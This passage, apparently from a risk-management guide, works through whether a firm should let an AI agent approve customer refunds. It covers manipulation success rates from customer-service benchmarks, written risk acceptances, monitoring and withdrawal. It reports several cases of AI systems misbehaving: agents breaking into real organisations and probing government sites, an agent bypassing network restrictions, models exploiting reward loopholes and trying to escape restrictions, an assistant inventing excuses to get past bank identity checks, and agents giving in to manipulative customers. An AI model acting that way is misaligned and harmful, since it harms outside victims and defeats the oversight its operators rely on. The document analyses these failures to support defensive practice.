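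*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when customers do argue. In a simulated shop, one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a customer with a plausible story and a forbidden goal, such as having a new gift card sent to an outside email address without the required approval. When the shop's AI agent refused, the customer tried something else, perhaps claiming that an earlier agent had agreed or asking for a manager. The agent had a written policy that explicitly prohibited the request, but it still failed in 28% of attempts when it ran on Claude Opus 4.8, 36% on GPT-5.6 Sol and 48% on Mistral Large 3.

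If 28% of the manipulative requests succeeded, the AI component with an hourly limit would lose $113,000 a year. The limit would hardly help, because 2,000 manipulative requests a year is only about one every four hours.

The 28% probably overstates the loss. Hashemi Rad and colleagues also counted a failure when the agent resisted the manipulation but then mishandled a legitimate request from the same customer, which might cost the firm nothing. Many real customers would also give up sooner than the simulated one. When the simulated customer had the same goal but no prepared tactics, Opus 4.8 failed 11.8% of the time. The test tasks were variations on only 17 stories, so different stories might give quite different rates. Even at 11.8%, the firm would lose about $48,000 a year, nearly twice its limit.

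Some customers may succeed more than 28% of the time. Opus 4.8's failure rate rose to 42% when the simulated customer first made an unrelated, honest request in the same conversation. Resending the whole policy before the attack did not help the two other models the researchers tried it on. Software that checked each proposed action against the shop's rules lowered the failure rate by about 8 percentage points on average across six models, but only from 28.2% to 26.7% for Opus 4.8.

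An earlier study also found rates above 6.0%. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, sent five models a single manipulative message in each of 100 customer service cases. After adjustment for the type of business and for the models that judged the replies, success rates ranged from 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2. Success varied even more by type of business, at about 56% for airline support, roughly 13% to 17% for a shopping hotline, and less than 10% for a second-hand marketplace. These models are older. They also had no payment tools, so a "success" was a reply that went along with the customer rather than an actual refund.

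Neither study included clerks. Customers this persistent might also fool more than 5% of clerks, and at 6.1% the reviewed clerks would exceed the annual limit. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person, but says using one won't always be feasible or worth the cost. The model's better resistance is only a prediction, so the firm can't use it in the calculation.

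The number of manipulative requests may rise too, as customers hand their complaints to AI assistants. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* describes an experiment by the testing company Vals AI, in which six assistants pursued a refund after the deadline had passed. xAI's Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash invented excuses to get round a bank's identity checks. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 sent eight messages in 12 weeks. Vals AI ran each assistant once, so the experiment can't show how common such behaviour is. But an increase of less than a quarter in manipulative requests would push the reviewed clerks over the annual limit. The AI component could handle 60,000 manipulative requests a year, but only if its 0.2% approval rate is right. If the rate is actually 5%, it would reach the limit at 2,400.

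The case also leaves out honest mistakes. If either arrangement overpaid one in 200 of the other 198,000 requests by $20, it would lose another $19,800 a year. That would put the reviewed clerks over the annual limit, but not the AI component with an hourly limit.

### The decision

With the original inputs, the firm could accept either clerks with a weekly review or the AI component with an hourly limit, and the AI component loses less. But the AI component is acceptable only if it approves fewer than 6.0% of manipulative requests, or about 4.7% if staff restart refunds without checking. Published rates fall both above and below these thresholds, so the firm should keep its clerks, add the weekly review, and test the AI component on its own refund desk before switching.

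The testers should know the firm's policies and be free to argue with the AI component for as long as a real customer could. If 65 distinct attempts all failed, the 95% upper limit on the approval rate would be about 4.6%, by the rule of three. The firm could then accept the AI component, provided the hourly and daily limits work as described and the agent cannot change them.

The firm could also try the AI component on a random tenth of requests for three months, with both limits in place. About 50 of those requests would be manipulative. Even if 28% of them succeeded, the firm's expected loss for the whole year would be about $23,000, which is within its limit.

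The weekly review should continue after the switch. Replacing the clerks removes one opportunity for theft, but an administrator who can change the limits or a manager who can issue refunds by hand could still steal. The calculation for the AI component does not include this risk.

The firm also has to control what the AI component tells customers, because the limits apply only to payments. During a repeated attack, the software would stop after 25 refunds of $200, but the AI component could keep telling customers that their refunds were approved. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a legal article, explains the danger through apparent authority, the rule that a company can be bound by an agent if the company's own conduct leads a reasonable customer to rely on that agent. A chatbot with the company's branding and an official role may count as such an agent.

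An honest customer given a wrong answer by the AI component might be able to show that he reasonably relied on it, though a customer who tricked the component would probably struggle to do so. Air Canada had to pay its misinformed passenger only C$812.02, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), but 250 mistaken promises of $200 each would reach this firm's event limit. The firm should let the AI component send only fixed replies, and have the payment software confirm a refund once it has gone through.

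If the AI component fails the test, the firm could still let it approve small refunds, say up to $40, and leave the rest to clerks. If every manipulative customer asked for $40 and 28% succeeded, the firm would lose $22,400 a year. Adding $1,000 for repeated attacks and $500 for theft by clerks brings the expected loss to $23,900, just within the limit.

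## Recording an acceptance, monitoring it and withdrawing it

Suppose the firm in the worked decision tries its AI component on a random tenth of refund requests for three months. Someone has to sign to accept that risk, and six weeks later someone else may have to judge whether the acceptance still covers what the desk is doing. The firm needs a written record because that person can't rely on memory.

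### What a written acceptance contains

The table shows what a record of the trial could contain.

| Part of the record | Entry for the refund trial |
|---|---|
| Scope | One named version of the model approves about 5,000 requests over three months. It can read the order named in the request and issue a refund. |
| Threats considered | Customers who lie or argue, and an attack that somebody repeats many times. Theft by administrators is outside this record. |
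| Evidence | The firm's own tests, with the number of distinct attempts, and published failure rates of up to 28%. |
| Residual risk | The firm expects to lose about $23,000 this year, including clerks' errors. One attack could cost $5,000, or $30,000 if staff restart refunds without looking. |
| Conditions | Refunds stop at $5,000 an hour and $40,000 a day. The model cannot change either limit. A manager reviews refunds every week. |
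| Owner | The finance director, who does not run the refund desk. |
| Expiry | The last day of the third month. |
| Events that reopen it | A change of model, tool, data source or permissions, a new class of attack, any hourly stop that an attack causes, or more than 14 successful manipulations. |

The threats entry also lists the threats the signer excluded, so that nobody later treats the signature as covering a dishonest administrator. The figure of 14 comes from the loss estimate, which assumes that 28% of about 50 manipulative requests succeed. If the desk finds a fifteenth successful request, the estimate was too low and the finance director has to decide again.

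The residual risk should be recorded in dollars or another plain quantity, because a label can stay the same while the risk grows. Anthropic rated the risk of Claude Opus 4.8 acting against its developer's intentions as "very low", the same as for the two models before it. But it said the risk was higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview, according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.8*.

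CMS also has its system owners document inherited risks, which come from suppliers and shared infrastructure. If a firm rents the model for its refund desk, it inherits the faults left by the model's developer and should record them even though it can't repair them.

### Plans of action and milestones

Companies often start using a system with known weaknesses that they intend to fix later. US federal agencies track these weaknesses in a plan of action and milestones. According to NIST's guide to monitoring (2021), the system owner lists the tasks needed to repair each weakness, along with their resources, milestones and completion dates. The owner also recommends whether to finish each task before or after authorisation. The plan also reflects the organisation's reasons for accepting any weaknesses it will not fix.

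Suppose the firm's tests show that restarting refunds resets the hourly total. Only the daily limit would then stop a repeated attack, which could cost up to $40,000 in a day instead of the $30,000 in the record. The firm should repair this fault before the trial starts. Suppose the tests also show that the clerk who handles disputed claims sees the model's summary but not the receipt. Fixing this could wait six weeks if a manager checks the disputed claims in the meantime. NIST calls a substitute like the manager's check a compensating control.

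Most organisations have more weaknesses than they can afford to repair, so NIST suggests spending most of the money on the systems where a failure would do the most harm. It also tells owners to keep the original plan whenever they update it. Otherwise a manager could move a completion date every month without leaving a record. Once a date has moved several times, the organisation has in practice accepted the weakness, and the risk owner should either sign an acceptance or pay for the repair.

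### Ongoing authorisation

An authorisation traditionally has an end date. At CMS it usually lasts three years, with control assessments, penetration tests (in which testers try to break in) and a recertification every year. Three years is a long time for an AI component. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 5.5 ten months later, with several models in between.

Under ongoing authorisation, the official replaces the end date with a schedule of reviews. *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* (Dempsey, Ross and Stine, 2014) sets two conditions for this. The system must first have passed an initial review of every control, and the organisation must have a monitoring programme that checks them all often enough and in enough depth. The paper gives the example that the official might look at the evidence weekly for high-impact systems, every two weeks for moderate-impact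 ones and monthly for low-impact ones. At each review, the official confirms that the risk is still acceptable or withholds agreement.

For high-impact and moderate-impact systems, Dempsey and colleagues also require someone independent to produce or analyse the monitoring results. The head of the refund desk should therefore not be the only person who counts the successful frauds against it. NIST replaced this guidance with its 2018 framework. Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization* quotes a passage from that framework which still allows a review frequency in place of an end date.

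The weakness of ongoing authorisation is that a system keeps running if everybody forgets about it, whereas with an end date its permission to run would lapse. The firm can get the benefits of both by having the payment software switch off automatic refunds whenever the finance director has not confirmed the acceptance by the due date.

### Changes that reopen a decision

Some events between scheduled reviews should prompt an immediate one. NIST lists new information about threats, a rise in the number of faults that monitoring finds, significant changes to the system or its supply chain, and a change of authorising official. If a new finance director takes over as authorising official, they should read the record and make their own decision, because the old signature shows only what their predecessor was willing to accept.

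NIST wrote its list for software in general. When part of the system is an AI component, four kinds of change deserve particular attention.

**A new model version.** Test results apply only to the version tested. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test that Anthropic reported. But a buyer who looked only at those scores would miss that, in agent tests without the safeguards used in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model Anthropic evaluated. NIST suggests that contracts require outside providers to report changes they have made or plan to make, which would give the firm time to rerun its own tests before the new version handles any refunds.

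**A new tool or data source** can make an agent far more dangerous, as when someone connects an agent that only drafted recommendations to the payment program. Connections that look harmless can matter as much. If an agent already reads customers' letters and can send email, giving it read-only access to the customer file completes the lethal trifecta.

**Wider permissions.** Suppose the firm raises the largest refund the AI component can approve from $200 to $500, and manipulative customers ask for the maximum. The expected loss from 14 successful manipulations during the trial rises from $2,800 to $7,000, even though the model is no easier to manipulate.

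**A new class of attack** can appear without any change at the firm, so a process that reviews only the firm's own changes will miss it. Somebody has to follow security research and suppliers' warnings, then check whether the firm's tests included anything similar. If they did not, the old test result does not show whether the system can resist the new attack.

A full review after every small change would be expensive, and staff would soon look for ways around it. NIST advises against reauthorising a system when monitoring already gives the official enough information. It also recommends closer monitoring of volatile controls, meaning those that change often. The refund desk's written policy might stay the same for a year while the model's instructions change every week. The firm could rerun a standard set of tests each time the instructions are reworded and reserve the full decision for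 the four changes above.

### Anthropic's judgement on Claude Opus 5.5

AI developers now publish some of their risk acceptances. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, it judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be "low". Misalignment means a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. By releasing the model, Anthropic accepted that risk, much of which falls on other people.

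The system card refers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) for its reasons. The report argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It also argues that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It lists several limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their abilities may change suddenly as they get larger.

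On 24 July, in the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic described the alignment risk of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as very low and reported no new concerning properties in Opus 5. Six days later it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations during tests. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report then raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". A published acceptance should be revised in this way when the evidence changes, although outsiders can't tell from "low", without a number, how much worse the risk became.

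Anthropic's own staff made the assessment. The Risk Report also includes a review of it by Claude, which might catch gaps in the argument but is not independent, since Claude is the subject. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), outside evaluators tested the model before release, including METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems. However, the system card's summary cites external testing as support for its finding on AI research ability, but not for its judgement on misalignment.

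An outside review of the misalignment argument appeared on 20 October, four weeks after the release. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote it for METR under the title *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers state that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during its review. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, they questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

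The review doesn't settle the question for Opus 5.5, because the August report covers models that existed in mid-July. Anthropic reports that the new model achieved the best scores to date on the company's automated audit of behaviour, but this is again Anthropic's own test.

METR had much wider access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was published on 5 November and covered the risk that AI systems speed up AI research. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but they also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different subjects, so the extra access may not explain why the second found more to dispute. Still, a reviewer who sees only the developer's argument can check its logic but not whether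 the developer left out inconvenient data.

Anthropic has handled the timing better before. In October 2025, it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), an assessment of deployed models, together with an internal review and an independent one by METR. Similarly, a company that asks an outsider to check its refund desk should get the findings before the finance director signs, while they can still affect the decision.

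### How an acceptance decays

An acceptance can become out of date even if nobody decides to change it. One common way is through exceptions. Suppose the firm raises its hourly limit to $9,000 for the weeks after Christmas, and in February nobody remembers to lower it. The number of such exceptions open at any time is roughly:

exceptions granted per month × average number of months each stays open

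If managers grant four exceptions a month and close each after two months, about eight are open at any time. If they still grant four a month but leave each open for a year, the number grows to 48. A rising total therefore doesn't necessarily mean that managers are granting more exceptions. An expiry date on each exception, enforced by software where possible, prevents most of this buildup.

When nothing goes wrong, people can also come to tolerate more risk than they originally accepted. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" for this in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986 a rubber seal in one of the shuttle's booster rockets failed and seven astronauts died. Engineers had found damage to such seals after earlier flights, although the design allowed for none. Those shuttles came back safely, so NASA gradually came to treat the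 damage as normal. After one flight the damage was a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist who helped investigate the disaster, objected that seals designed to suffer no damage had no safety factor once they were damaged.

In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI. He argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable although they know it isn't. Because it usually works, they give models more authority and drop human checks. In his words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison (2025) quotes and endorses Rehberger's essay in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*.

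A quiet period is weak evidence of low risk when attacks are rare. The firm assumed that somebody would find a repeatable attack in one year out of five. If so, the chance of three years without one is 0.8³, or about 51%. Suppose the finance director initially thought the true rate was equally likely to be one year in five or one year in 50. Three quiet years would reduce the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 35%. Even 35% is too low if attackers were busy elsewhere or the firm would not have noticed an attack.

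A company may still relax a control. If Herley is right that evidence can justify adding controls but hardly ever removing them, reading Vaughan strictly, as forbidding any relaxation, would make removing them even harder. If the firm has good reasons to drop the second approval on $40 refunds, it should test the desk without that approval, record the new expected loss and have the risk owner sign again. In the cases that worry Vaughan and Rehberger, the practice changed first and the standard changed later to match it.

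### Near misses, overridden alerts and time to detection

A company can look for decay in its controls before it suffers a loss by tracking near misses, which are errors or attacks that got past some controls before another stopped them. If the hourly limit stops an attack on the refund desk, the company loses little, but the AI component has already approved $5,000 in false refunds. The company should record which control stopped each attempt, because if the last control is stopping a growing share, the earlier ones are failing. Reports of near misses may also fall because staff have stopped reporting them, and planted false claims help the company tell this apart from a real decline.

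Overridden alerts show whether people still do what the firm assumed in its acceptance record. The firm's estimate of $5,000 for a repeated attack depends on somebody investigating before restarting refunds. If the log shows that staff restarted them within 30 seconds on 19 of the last 20 occasions, the limit still works but staff are no longer investigating. The applicable estimate is then the $30,000 that the firm calculated for restarting without investigating.

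Time to detection is how long a failure continues before somebody notices. The firm can work out the longest time it can afford:

longest acceptable time = largest acceptable loss ÷ loss per unit of time

With its $50,000 event limit, the firm has 25 working days to notice and stop losses caused by the dishonest clerk, and ten hours for those caused by an attacker held to $5,000 an hour. The firm should use drills to measure how long noticing and stopping a loss each take. If a manager postpones the weekly review for a month, that delay uses up most of the 25 days.

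Controls can also fail without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August report that classifiers meant to catch requests related to biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. The gap lasted 11 months, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that Anthropic had not noticed it earlier. Anthropic then downgraded the verdict it had published on this risk in February.

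The gap shows that an assessor can accept a risk by relying on a control that is switched off, though it isn't evidence that any contractor did harm. A daily test through the same route, using a harmless request that the classifier should block, would probably have exposed the problem within a day. The refund firm could run a similar test by trying a dummy refund above the limit each morning.

Measures like these need thresholds set in advance. CMS's dashboard issues an alert when a metric exceeds the agency's defined tolerance. Without a threshold, managers can explain away each month's figure as only slightly worse than the last.

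### Stopping a system that people depend on

Under NIST's rules, an authorising official can withdraw an authorisation if monitoring reveals an unacceptable rise in risk, or if the system's owner breaks a policy or a condition of the authorisation. If the refund desk stops its weekly reviews, the official can withdraw the authorisation for that alone, even if no loss has occurred. All activity on the system stops after a withdrawal, and the official can authorise it again once the owner has fixed the faults.

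Withdrawing an acceptance is harder in practice because people come to depend on the system. During the trial, the AI component handles about 55 requests a day, which the clerks could take over. After a full switch it would handle about 550, and the firm might have no clerks left to do the work. The finance director would then have to choose between closing the desk and running it at a risk the firm no longer accepts. The record should therefore specify who can stop the component, how quickly, and who will do its work. The firm should rehearse the handover while it still has the clerks.

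### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had assumed that the agents would stay isolated from one another. Hugging Face was harmed but had no say in whether the test was safe enough to run.

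The attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Detection therefore took about a week, and the victim reported the attack first. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

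Anthropic's breaches followed a similar pattern. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during security evaluations, the earliest in April. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese report on Anthropic's later account, Anthropic had deliberately weakened the models' safeguards for the tests and relied on an outside evaluator's environment to contain them. The environment was meant to have no internet access, and the models were told it had none, but it was misconfigured. One invented target also had the same name as a real website.

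The three organisations bore the loss. Anthropic stopped its external security evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It concluded that it should not have depended on a single layer of defence. It now uses classifiers that block a suspicious action before it takes effect, end the test and alert a person, and it asks outside evaluators to verify their isolation before they start.

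There were earlier warnings. ITmedia reports that in February Anthropic saw signs that a model in training was exploiting loopholes to earn rewards, and it undid three days of training. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found loopholes, broken tasks or wrong settings in more than 10% of the environments in use. Anthropic later trained a model on 80 environments with such loopholes. In simulations, that model tried to escape its restrictions and attack other systems, while the same model without this training behaved less dangerously. The experiment is a reason to count the loopholes as near misses, though it doesn't prove that they caused the breaches.

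People disagreed about what caused the breaches. Anthropic wrote to the US Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a position it later walked back, according to thezvi. In its August account, Anthropic also blamed the models for recklessness and for interpreting evidence to fit what they already believed. Correcting the setting may be enough if it was the only cause, but if the models contributed, everyone who accepted the risk of using them for other work should review that decision.

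OpenAI's agents also reached US government websites during the summer, including a Medicare portal. OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had probed government sites, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026). Again, OpenAI had assumed that the agents would stay within their limits, and the risk fell on the agencies and the people whose data they hold. Until OpenAI told them, the agencies could not know to check their records for an AI agent's activity. An acceptance that puts outsiders at risk should therefore set a deadline, in hours or days, for telling them about a failure.

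By 25 September OpenAI had paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to the government sites. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) linked it to an agent that had bypassed a network restriction five days earlier and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards. That condition leaves OpenAI to judge its own readiness. A firmer one would specify a test and an outsider to check the result.

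Since then, according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, has resigned in protest, and OpenAI has fired three safety researchers. Robinson argues that AI companies need to change their culture as well as their rules. Resignations can't show whether the new safeguards work, and thezvi is a committed critic of the industry. But a company that withdraws an acceptance needs people who will say when it is too early to restore it, and OpenAI has lost at least one of them. At Anthropic, the change since October has been in outside access. METR's November review drew on extensive data that its October reviewers did not have.

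The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra is different because an internal test triggered it. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October but dropped the plan after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI itself bore the cost of the delay, and no customer yet depended on the model.
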